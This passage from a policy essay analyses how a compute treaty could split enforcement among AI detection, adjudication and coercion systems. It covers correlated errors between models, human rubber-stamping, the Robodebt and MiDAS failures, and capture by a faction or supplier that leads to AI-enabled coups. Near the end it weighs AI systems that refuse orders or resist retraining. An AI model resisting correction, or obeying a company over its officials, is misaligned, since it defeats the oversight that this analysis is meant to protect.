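Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found a link between ability and similarity in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, a study of 130 models. Their measure corrects for chance agreement, since two unrelated models that are each 90 per cent accurate will agree on at least 81 per cent of questions because both are right. After this correction, more capable models still made more similar mistakes. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after accounting for accuracy.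 An adjudicator might likewise be too easily convinced by a file from a detector that reasons as it does. The study used multiple-choice questions and did not establish what causes the similarity.

Newer models still tend to make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Across the six leading models in the study, the average correlation between errors was 0.42 for pairs from different providers and 0.40 for pairs from the same one. A correlation of 0 means that one judge's errors don't help predict another's, and 1 means that they always err together.

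These correlations can be used to estimate how often the treaty would produce wrongful orders. If the detector is wrong about a share *p* of honest centres, the adjudicator is wrong about a share *q*, and their errors have correlation *r*, then both are wrong about a share *pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)). With *p* at 2 per cent and *q* at 10 per cent, that share is 0.002 + 0.042*r*.

| Correlation | Where Hossain and colleagues found it | Wrongful orders among 990 honest centres |
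|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nowhere (the independent case) | 2 |
| 0.07 | A leading model paired with a small open one | 5 |
| 0.21 | Average among ten judges built on five small open models | 11 |
| 0.42 | Leading models from different providers | 19 |

The conversion is rough because judging chatbot answers may produce different errors from reading electricity meters. A correlation of 0.21 has the same effect as the detector and adjudicator sharing half of their false flags. At 0.42, the adjudicator confirms nearly every false flag it receives.

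The low correlation in the second row is a weak reason to pair a leading model with a small open one, meaning a model that anyone can download and run, because the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. Even at a correlation of 0.07, an adjudicator that was wrong in a third of both guilty and innocent cases would approve about 11 wrongful orders and only about six rightful ones.

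A larger panel of AI adjudicators wouldn't help much either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information as *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent judges. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more with the same correlation could never raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time.

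Kohli found that human annotators did better on the same measure, where they were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. These results are a good argument for human judges in the treaty's court, but only if the judges read the evidence themselves, because a judge who starts from the adjudicating AI's draft may repeat its errors.

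The measured correlations also vary widely. Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.74 in the forecasting study, but *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found only 0.12 between models with the same two names over 62 tasks. A group of other models in the 2026 study averaged 0.90. The correlation evidently depends a lot on the task and the model version, so the signatories would have to measure it on their own cases.

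The three systems could also be chosen for their differences. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed the writing of 38 models in pairs to measure how alike the models are, since texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. On ten separate tests, the most different pairs had about half as much correlated failure as the most similar ones, but they still failed together more often than chance would predict.

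Making the systems work in different ways may help a little. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models translated programming tasks into pairs of formal specifications. When both specifications in a pair were wrong, using a different formal language for each reduced how often they contained the same error, from 25 to 22 per cent on one test and from 10 to 6 per cent on another. For the treaty, a larger change might be to have the detector read electricity meters and the adjudicator start from chip records, so that they use different evidence.

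### What the adjudicator never sees

Some shared error comes from the case itself, so it would remain however different the models were. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), different models estimated unknown quantities, and their errors had a correlation of 0.59. Errors were not distinguishably more alike among models from the same family. Some questions led most of the models to err in the same direction.

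A case file can do the same to a court, because the detector decides what goes into it. Suppose the detector runs 20 tests on each data centre, such as the steadiness of the load or the heat from the cooling system, and an honest centre has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each test. Across 990 honest centres, those tests produce the 20 or so false flags.

The file on a flagged centre then lists one failed test and correctly states that only one honest centre in 1,000 would fail it. If the adjudicator assumes that 95 per cent of cheats would fail the test, and uses the known cheating rate of 1 per cent, it will calculate a 91 per cent chance of guilt. The true figure is 32 per cent, because the detector ran 20 tests and left 19 of them out of the file. This error occurs even though no part of the chain gave false information and the adjudicator calculated correctly from the file it received.

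The remedy is to make the inspectorate list every test it ran, including those the centre passed, and let the court ask for the raw readings. This makes the files longer and the hearings slower. It would also increase communication between the inspectorate and the court, which the signatories may want to limit to hinder collusion.

Cheats that the detector misses never reach the court. The inspectorate could catch some of them by visiting unflagged centres at random, but visiting 50 of the 970 or so each round would give it only about a 5 per cent chance per round of reaching any particular cheat. Random visits are more useful for estimating, over several years, how many cheats the detector misses.

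### Delay, queues and emergency bypasses

A chain can reach the right decision too late to stop the violation. Suppose the illegal run at the suspected data centre would take 60 days. The detector needs 21 days of steady load before it flags the site. The inspectorate spends 7 days on the file, the operator gets 14 days to answer, and the court takes 7 days to rule. The agency cuts the power on day 49. The generators then start, and an order to disable them takes another week, so the run stops on day 56, 4 days before it would have finished. A company with a quarter more chips would have finished on day 48, before the first order.

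Faster software would not remove most of this delay. Financial firms have a similar problem when they watch for market abuse. According to A-Team Insight's *Real-Time Surveillance is Still a Misnomer, but AI is Shortening the Window*, the firms' systems can produce an alert the second a trade goes through, but few firms have the capacity to review it and act immediately.

Queues make the delay unpredictable. Suppose a court receives *a* cases a month and can decide *c*. In the simplest queueing model, where cases arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, the average time from filing to ruling is 1/(*c* − *a*) months. If the detector screens all 1,000 centres monthly, it sends about 29 cases, and a court that can decide 40 takes about three days on average to rule. If the share of honest centres it wrongly flags rises from 2 to 3 per cent, the court receives about 39 cases and the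 average time grows to more than five weeks. A cheating company might deliberately cause this by running heavy but legal loads at its other sites.

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, study this kind of bottleneck, where people can override an algorithm but there are too few of them. In their model, managers adjust a risk threshold according to the backlog and the algorithm's current reliability. A busy court might similarly send its human judges only the most doubtful cases. That would keep the queue short, but a shared error can make a case look certain, and the judges would then never see it.

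Officials will want to bypass the court in an emergency, such as when a run is two days from finishing or somebody is about to release a virus. They would use the coercion system first and seek an order later. Suppose the agency does this for one flag in ten, chosen without regard to guilt. About two of the 20 honest centres then lose power without a hearing, and the court wrongly convicts nearly two of the rest, so the bypass almost doubles the number of wrongful shutdowns. If the bypass also left the lock open for a tenth of the year, a faulty coercion system would have a further one-in-1,000 chance of using force without authority.

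A narrower bypass would do less damage. It could allow a 24-hour pause, after which power would return automatically unless a duty judge had signed an order. A company can usually restart a training run from its last saved copy, so it would lose about a day to a wrongful pause. The bypass would be more dangerous at a site where a power cut is harder to undo.

### Violators who change their methods

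Delay also affects what rule-breakers do next. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that chooses how much to invest in detection and a firm that can break the rules. If the regulator catches and punishes the firm, the firm can pay to redesign the violation, and the regulator then has to detect the new version. In the model's three stable outcomes, the firm complies from the start, stops once the regulator recognises what it is doing, or keeps redesigning indefinitely.

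A simplified version with invented numbers shows why the amount of enforcement matters. Suppose a hidden training programme is worth 1 a month to a company, and each redesign costs 3, including the fine. If the enforcer takes six months to recognise each new version, the company gains 6 for every 3 it spends and keeps cheating. If recognition takes four months, cheating still pays, but the court hears three cases a year instead of two. The company gives up only when recognition takes less than three months.

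This matches the main finding of Jin and colleagues that, below a threshold, more monitoring can create more work for the regulator without reducing the total harm. The threshold also rises if the firm can use AI to make redesign cheaper. In the example, halving the cost of redesign to 1.5 means recognition within two months no longer deters the company. If the AI's flags need human review and there are too few reviewers, the rate of false flags matters as much as how intensively the regulator looks for violations.

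*Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI* distinguishes between detection and recognition in competition law, and the gap between the two is a problem for a split enforcer. The detector at the suspected data centre may register the heavy load within days, but the enforcer has not recognised the violation until the court decides that four runs below the limit count as one. Each handover before that decision gives the company more time to profit from the current version.

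The court could revise its interpretation more often, but companies may learn to predict the revisions. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) found in a simulation that ordinary rule updates reduced harm but did not reliably stop firms from crowding near the legal boundary. The paper suggests choosing some audits at random while keeping the rules public. For the treaty, the size limit would be public, but nobody would know which sites inspectors would visit next.

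### The pressure to merge the parts again

After an illegal run finishes on day 48 of a 49-day process, it will be easy to argue for merging the three parts. A merged system has no handovers and no queue for the court. Everyone can see the run that escaped, but the 18 or so honest centres that the adjudicator protected each month just look like centres where nothing happened. The argument for merging is even stronger for biological weapons, because many governments would accept 38 wrongful laboratory shutdowns to stop one release of a virus.

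Parking enforcement shows the same temptation on a small scale. In Rutgers Center for Urban Policy Research's *Human review, responsibility should be the 'core feature' of AI solutions*, experts say many cities have too few enforcement staff, which makes automated ticketing attractive, but trained human reviewers are still critical for approving tickets. A wrong parking ticket is easy to refund. The temptation would probably be greater where missing a violation could cause a catastrophe.

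The parts can also merge in practice without anyone deciding that they should. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* warns that human oversight may become a procedural checkpoint if reviewers have no realistic time for scrutiny. If hurried judges started approving half of the false flags instead of a tenth, wrongful orders would rise from two to about ten. That is almost as bad as if the two systems shared half their errors, even though the institutions would still be separate.

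Smaller measures to save time have similar effects. Running the detector and the adjudicator on the same model makes files easier to exchange but gives the two systems the same blind spots. A shared database saves copying but gives the systems that use it a common cause of failure. If the court signs a stock of blank orders for emergencies, the lock no longer restrains whoever holds them, and the risk of unauthorised force rises back towards one in 100. Each measure might look reasonable to officials thinking only about the most recent delay.

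Some changes would save time while keeping the parts separate. If the detector wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest centres instead of 2, the court would receive about 19 cases a month and could rule on each in a day or two. Wrongful orders would also halve, provided the errors stayed independent. The operator could prepare its answer while the inspectorate finished the file, saving a week. If the first order also covered the generators, the site would then lose all its power on day 42, six days before even the faster run could finish.

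## Who controls each part

People are meant to stay in charge of every part of a split enforcer, with inspectors running the detection system, judges the adjudicator and officers the coercion system. But they may not have control in practice. An inspector may be unable to tell whether a report from the detection system is sound, and a judge may understand a draft ruling but see it too late to refuse it. Even if the inspector, judge and officer are all competent and quick, they are a poor check on one another if one government can dismiss all three.

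### Whether overseers can judge the work

Rost breaks accountability into three checks. Transparency means overseers can see what an institution does and why. Answerability means they can make its staff justify their decisions. Sanctions are the penalties for doing badly. In an ordinary agency, one strong check can make up for a weak one. Central bankers may say little about their reasoning, but a parliament can still question them and appoint others.

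Rost argues that the checks all weaken together when a system is far more capable than its overseers, because they all depend on people being able to evaluate its work. Overseers gain little from seeing reasoning they cannot follow. They also cannot tell a good justification from a bad one, or know when the system deserves a penalty.

Suppose three checks work independently and each exposes a bad practice half the time. All three will miss it in one case in eight. But if the overseers cannot evaluate the system's work in four cases out of ten, every check fails in those cases. The share missed by all three then rises to nearly half, even if the checks work as before in the other cases.

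Rost studied a single superintelligent system and left open the case of several systems that check one another, though Rost suggests that any workable proposal would need them. How far the analysis applies to a split enforcer depends on the part. Anyone can see whether the coercion system opened the right breaker and closed it 72 hours later, so the three checks should work on it about as well as on an ordinary agency. The adjudicator is harder to oversee, but judges can compare its draft with the evidence in a file of limited length. Rost's argument applies most strongly to detection. If the system reports a 14 per cent chance of cheating because of patterns in power use that no engineer can follow, inspectors cannot defend or correct the figure.

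They could still judge the system by its results, and Rost suggests using such systems only in fields where this is possible. Inspectors can use genuine chip records to count the operations in a finished training run and check whether the detection system was right about the run's size. But a successful shutdown can remove the evidence. If the enforcer stops the four runs at the suspected data centre before anyone merges them, nobody may ever find out whether the engineers planned to do so.

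Using several systems helps when two detection systems disagree about a site, because inspectors who cannot follow either one still know that something needs investigating. Agreement is less informative, since models tend to share errors. The inspectors, the judges and any commission that reviews them could also lose their understanding of a case at the same time if they all need an AI to explain the case file.

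Rost sees several sources of pressure to expand a successful system's mandate. Legislatures may give it more tasks, officials may let it exceed its powers in a crisis and approve this afterwards, or the limits of its job may turn out to be vague. Splitting the enforcer helps most with vague limits, because the inspectorate has to persuade a court that four runs count as one. Splitting does little to stop grateful governments from giving all three institutions more to do.

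### Robodebt

Even people who understand a decision need a chance to refuse it before it takes effect. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, gave officials very little chance to do so. Its software compared the income employers had reported to the tax office with the income welfare recipients had declared. If the figures differed and the recipient did not explain why, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period, recalculated the benefit and raised a debt.

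This method could produce a debt that the person didn't owe. Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. They earned A$13,000 that year, an average of A$500 a fortnight. The software would treat them as having earned A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights when they earned nothing, and could issue a demand for part of the benefit back. The law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight.

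*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reprints the official inquiry's overview, which describes the manual reviews that software replaced. Officers had reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacting recipients and, if necessary, employers before deciding whether anyone owed money. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notifications a week. At the old pace, officers would have needed 43 years to review the roughly 867,000 possible overpayments in the original plan.

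The department wanted as little staff involvement as possible, so it left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters to make people respond online. Pilots had shown that only about 40 per cent of people made contact. Since not responding led to a debt, it was predictable that many debts would be based on averaging. By late January 2017, 76 per cent of the people who had been through the online system had debts of this kind.

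In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), a Federal Court judgment on compensation, the judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million.

Australia had an independent adjudicator, a tribunal that heard appeals. The tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous decisions, but the government kept using it. Government lawyers had also warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman depended on the department for evidence against the department, and when it investigated, the department at first supplied only a later opinion that supported averaging.

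The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials tell senior staff about tribunal cases that raise significant legal issues, and that the tribunal's successor publish important rulings. The treaty's court should be able to suspend a detection method as well as publicise its rulings. If it could only acquit one data centre at a time, it might reject the same faulty test at site after site while the inspectorate went on using it.

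The government paid A$112 million under a 2021 Robodebt settlement, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million. The total cost to the government has passed A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Ministers had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives mid-2028 as the expected start of payments for individually assessed claims, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

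### MiDAS and the collectors who could not stop

In October 2013 Michigan began using software called MiDAS to find unemployment fraud, rule on it and collect the money. According to Justia's summary of one resulting court case, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), no human took part in the fraud determination. MiDAS sent suspects a multiple-choice questionnaire and could find them guilty of fraud if they made a wrong choice or didn't return it. If they did not protest within 30 days, the finding became final, and the state could then garnish their wages or take their tax refunds.

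The software had generated more than 50,000 potential fraud cases by August 2015, and an initial state review found a 93 per cent error rate, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). Bridge Magazine reported that the review covered more than 20,000 claims. The error rate applied to findings that no human had checked, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*.

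On Michigan's organisation chart, one team handled fraud findings and another collected the money. But the head of the collection unit testified that she had no role in deciding who had committed fraud, did not know about the error rate and could not stop collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. Her staff told callers with questions about a ruling to hang up and call a different number.

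If a coercion system obeys every valid order, the people who use force can't choose their targets, but they also can't do anything about a mistake. The treaty's enforcement agency would need at least a right to pause an order and send it back to the court, and the operator would need a way to reach someone with that right.

In Michigan, a staff lawyer testified that his recommendations against the automated fraud findings were ignored. But in August 2015, after 22 months, the agency's director switched off automatic rulings because staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. Soon afterwards, a federal official told her that an automated system could not lawfully make such findings. She disputed this.

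The results in court were mixed. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the claimants could receive damages, and the state then agreed to pay $20 million (Michigan Public, 2022). In January 2024, a judge approved the settlement for about 3,000 people, though the software had wrongly accused about 40,000 (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). In a separate federal case, an appeals court gave two supervisors immunity. The court pointed out that the four remaining claimants had received notices and could have appealed before the state collected anything (FindLaw, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*).

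State law offered five stages of appeal, but someone who missed the first notice might use none of them. Gilman argues that legal protections such as due process developed to restrain human officials and are not enough on their own for automated fraud detection in welfare.

Neither Robodebt nor MiDAS used anything like advanced AI. Both mostly applied fixed rules, and a better system would have made fewer mistakes. Data centre operators also have lawyers, unlike most people on benefits. The more useful lesson is that both schemes counted silence against the accused by default, whereas a lock leaves a data centre's power on until a judge signs an order to cut it.

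### Judges who sign everything

A required signature is a weak safeguard if the signer does not read carefully first. In *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report for a US government advisory body, Karanicolas (2024) argues that a "human in the loop" is an unsatisfactory safeguard because human review of automated decisions is not always meaningful. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture, the law professor and former Justice Department lawyer Rozenshtein (2025) similarly warns that such review could become rubber-stamping.

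Rost gives an example from criminal courts. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, as long as they received warnings about its limitations. The developer kept the method secret, and the warnings gave judges no way to check the predictions. Later research found the program's predictions were no better than those of untrained volunteers with very little information.

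Judges may also learn to defer to the AI because its draft orders are usually right. In the earlier example, with nine rightful and two wrongful drafts a month, a judge who signed them all without reading them would be right 82 per cent of the time. The temptation to defer grows as the AI improves. If only one draft in 100 were wrong, a judge who read all 132 orders in a year would expect to find about one mistake, and might reasonably wonder whether the effort was worthwhile.

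The court could test its judges the way they would test the adjudicator, by giving them drafts that contain known errors. These drafts would be marked with a key that the breakers do not accept. Judges could also write down a provisional view before they see the AI's draft. That takes longer, but the treaty's court receives only about 29 cases a month. If each case took a judge three days, the court would need four or five full-time judges. At the same rate, Robodebt's 20,000 letters a week would have needed about 12,000 judges.

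Fast-moving threats leave less room for this. In an imagined example from Rozenshtein, a foreign military AI probes the American power grid at 3.47 a.m. An American system detects the probe, then chooses and launches a counterattack under authority that officials delegated in advance. Within three minutes it has disrupted foreign military networks. An officer learns of the counterattack at 3.51 and the president at 7.30. Humans authorised it in a sense, but before there was a specific threat to assess.

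### One government or company behind every part

Even if detection, adjudication and coercion each had an attentive controller, all three controllers could still take instructions from the same source. Rozenshtein thinks AI could make this much easier within the US government. American presidents have never fully controlled the executive branch, because one person cannot supervise nearly three million employees, and officials can delay or quietly resist. An AI trained on a president's speeches and orders could check every memo against the president's likely wishes, and could supply a presidential opinion on questions the president had never considered.

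Rozenshtein says today's technology is enough for this. He argues that the government took a first step in 2025, when it used an AI model to classify employees' replies to an email about their jobs. Sorting emails gives far less power than controlling decisions, and officials could still ignore an AI's advice or leak it. His argument still shows a weakness in enforcers within one country. If the inspectorate, the court and the enforcement agency all ran their work through software that reflected one leader's preferences, they could act as one body despite having separate heads and budgets.

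The software's supplier could have the same influence. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence argues that governments will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. If AI research speeds up sharply, a company a few months ahead might end up with systems so much stronger that nobody else's could defend against them. Police and armed forces would then depend on that company. It could train its systems to obey its chief executive instead of the officials who bought them, or keep its best systems for itself.

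Either route could lead to an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power by using AI to do the work of soldiers and officials. Coups have usually needed many people to cooperate, so enough refusals could stop them. AI that followed orders would remove that obstacle. Under the treaty, a faction that controlled all three parts could invent a violation, sign the order and cut the power to any data centre with a locked breaker, including those that ran its opponents' AI.

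The treaty's enforcer would be a fairly poor tool for taking over a country because it could only switch off data centres. An enforcer that also policed weapons or pathogens would need cameras, laboratories and armed units, which would make it much more useful to a faction attempting a takeover.

### Keeping the controllers apart

The obvious remedy is to appoint the three heads separately, and Madison relied on separate appointment to give officials rival motives. But if the same majority of signatories appoints all three in the same year, a faction can fill all three posts by winning one vote. If the heads serve nine-year terms that start three years apart, a faction has to keep its majority for at least six years to appoint all three. The signatories would also have to make the heads hard to dismiss, or a new majority could remove them all.

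Multinational custody protects the power to retrain or replace the systems. Suppose there are 15 signatories in three rival blocs of five. Under majority rule, two blocs could retrain the adjudicator against the wishes of the third. If a change needed three votes in every bloc, no bloc could be overruled, but three countries in one bloc could stop an urgent repair. Whatever the voting rule, the country hosting the machines could send soldiers to seize them.

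Using different suppliers works only while several companies can make systems that are good enough. The Planned Obsolescence post discusses trying to keep companies level with one another, but describes a conflict with safety, because a tighter race leaves less time to make the systems trustworthy. A split enforcer could depend less on the leading company by using simple software wherever possible, though this may not be possible for detection.

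Public logs would let outsiders notice if the parts began to serve one faction. The Robodebt commission recommended that the government publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them. It also recommended that the government consider giving a body the power to audit such systems. Karanicolas thinks agencies should withhold information only if releasing it would clearly harm enforcement more than it would benefit the public. The inspectorate might therefore publish its case files after a delay, leaving out details that would help other sites cheat.

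Publicity may not be enough, however. Newspapers were full of stories about false Robodebt claims by January 2017, but the scheme continued for almost three more years. Karanicolas argues that accountability requires both transparency and a public that can affect policy. A log should therefore trigger action, such as automatically suspending coercion when an entry lacks the court's signature.

The last safeguard is a person at the breaker who can refuse. Suppose each officer would refuse an unlawful order 30 per cent of the time and a lawful one 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If every officer present has to agree before the power goes off, adding officers has these effects:

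| Officers who must agree | Unlawful orders stopped | Lawful orders stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% |
| 3 | 66% | 14% |
| 5 | 83% | 23% |

Three officers might be a sensible compromise for a data centre, where a blocked order can go back to the court. Their independence is again doubtful, because a faction could choose officers it trusted or threaten the families of the others. The officers would also need to see the ruling and some of the evidence, or they would be in the same position as Michigan's collectors.

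### Obedient systems and the people they obey

These safeguards matter more as the AI becomes easier to control, because the main danger shifts from the coercion system itself to whoever can issue it a valid order. Better locks and stricter training make an AI less able to take power, but they also make it a more dependable tool for a government that has captured the court.

Designers could instead allow the AI to refuse orders. Rozenshtein mentions proposals for "law-following AI" with constitutional limits built into the models, but adds that nobody has worked out how to teach a model what following the law means. At the data centre, such a system might refuse an order against a company that the court had just acquitted. But a captured court could retrain it to stop refusing. A system that resisted the retraining would protect the company, but it would be just as hard to correct if it had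 misunderstood the law.

A narrower power of refusal avoids part of this problem. The coercion system could refuse to open a breaker and could alert people in several countries, but it could never open one on its own judgment or resist replacement. A mistaken refusal would leave a data centre running, and the court would have time to correct the mistake if the training run were still weeks from finishing. But it could be disastrous if the system wrongly refused to stop a weapon that someone was about to use.

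Human capture would also bring back some of the risk from the AI. A faction that dismissed the inspectors, judges and officers who might object would have fewer people to notice if the systems were pursuing aims of their own, so it would have to trust the systems more than the signatories did.
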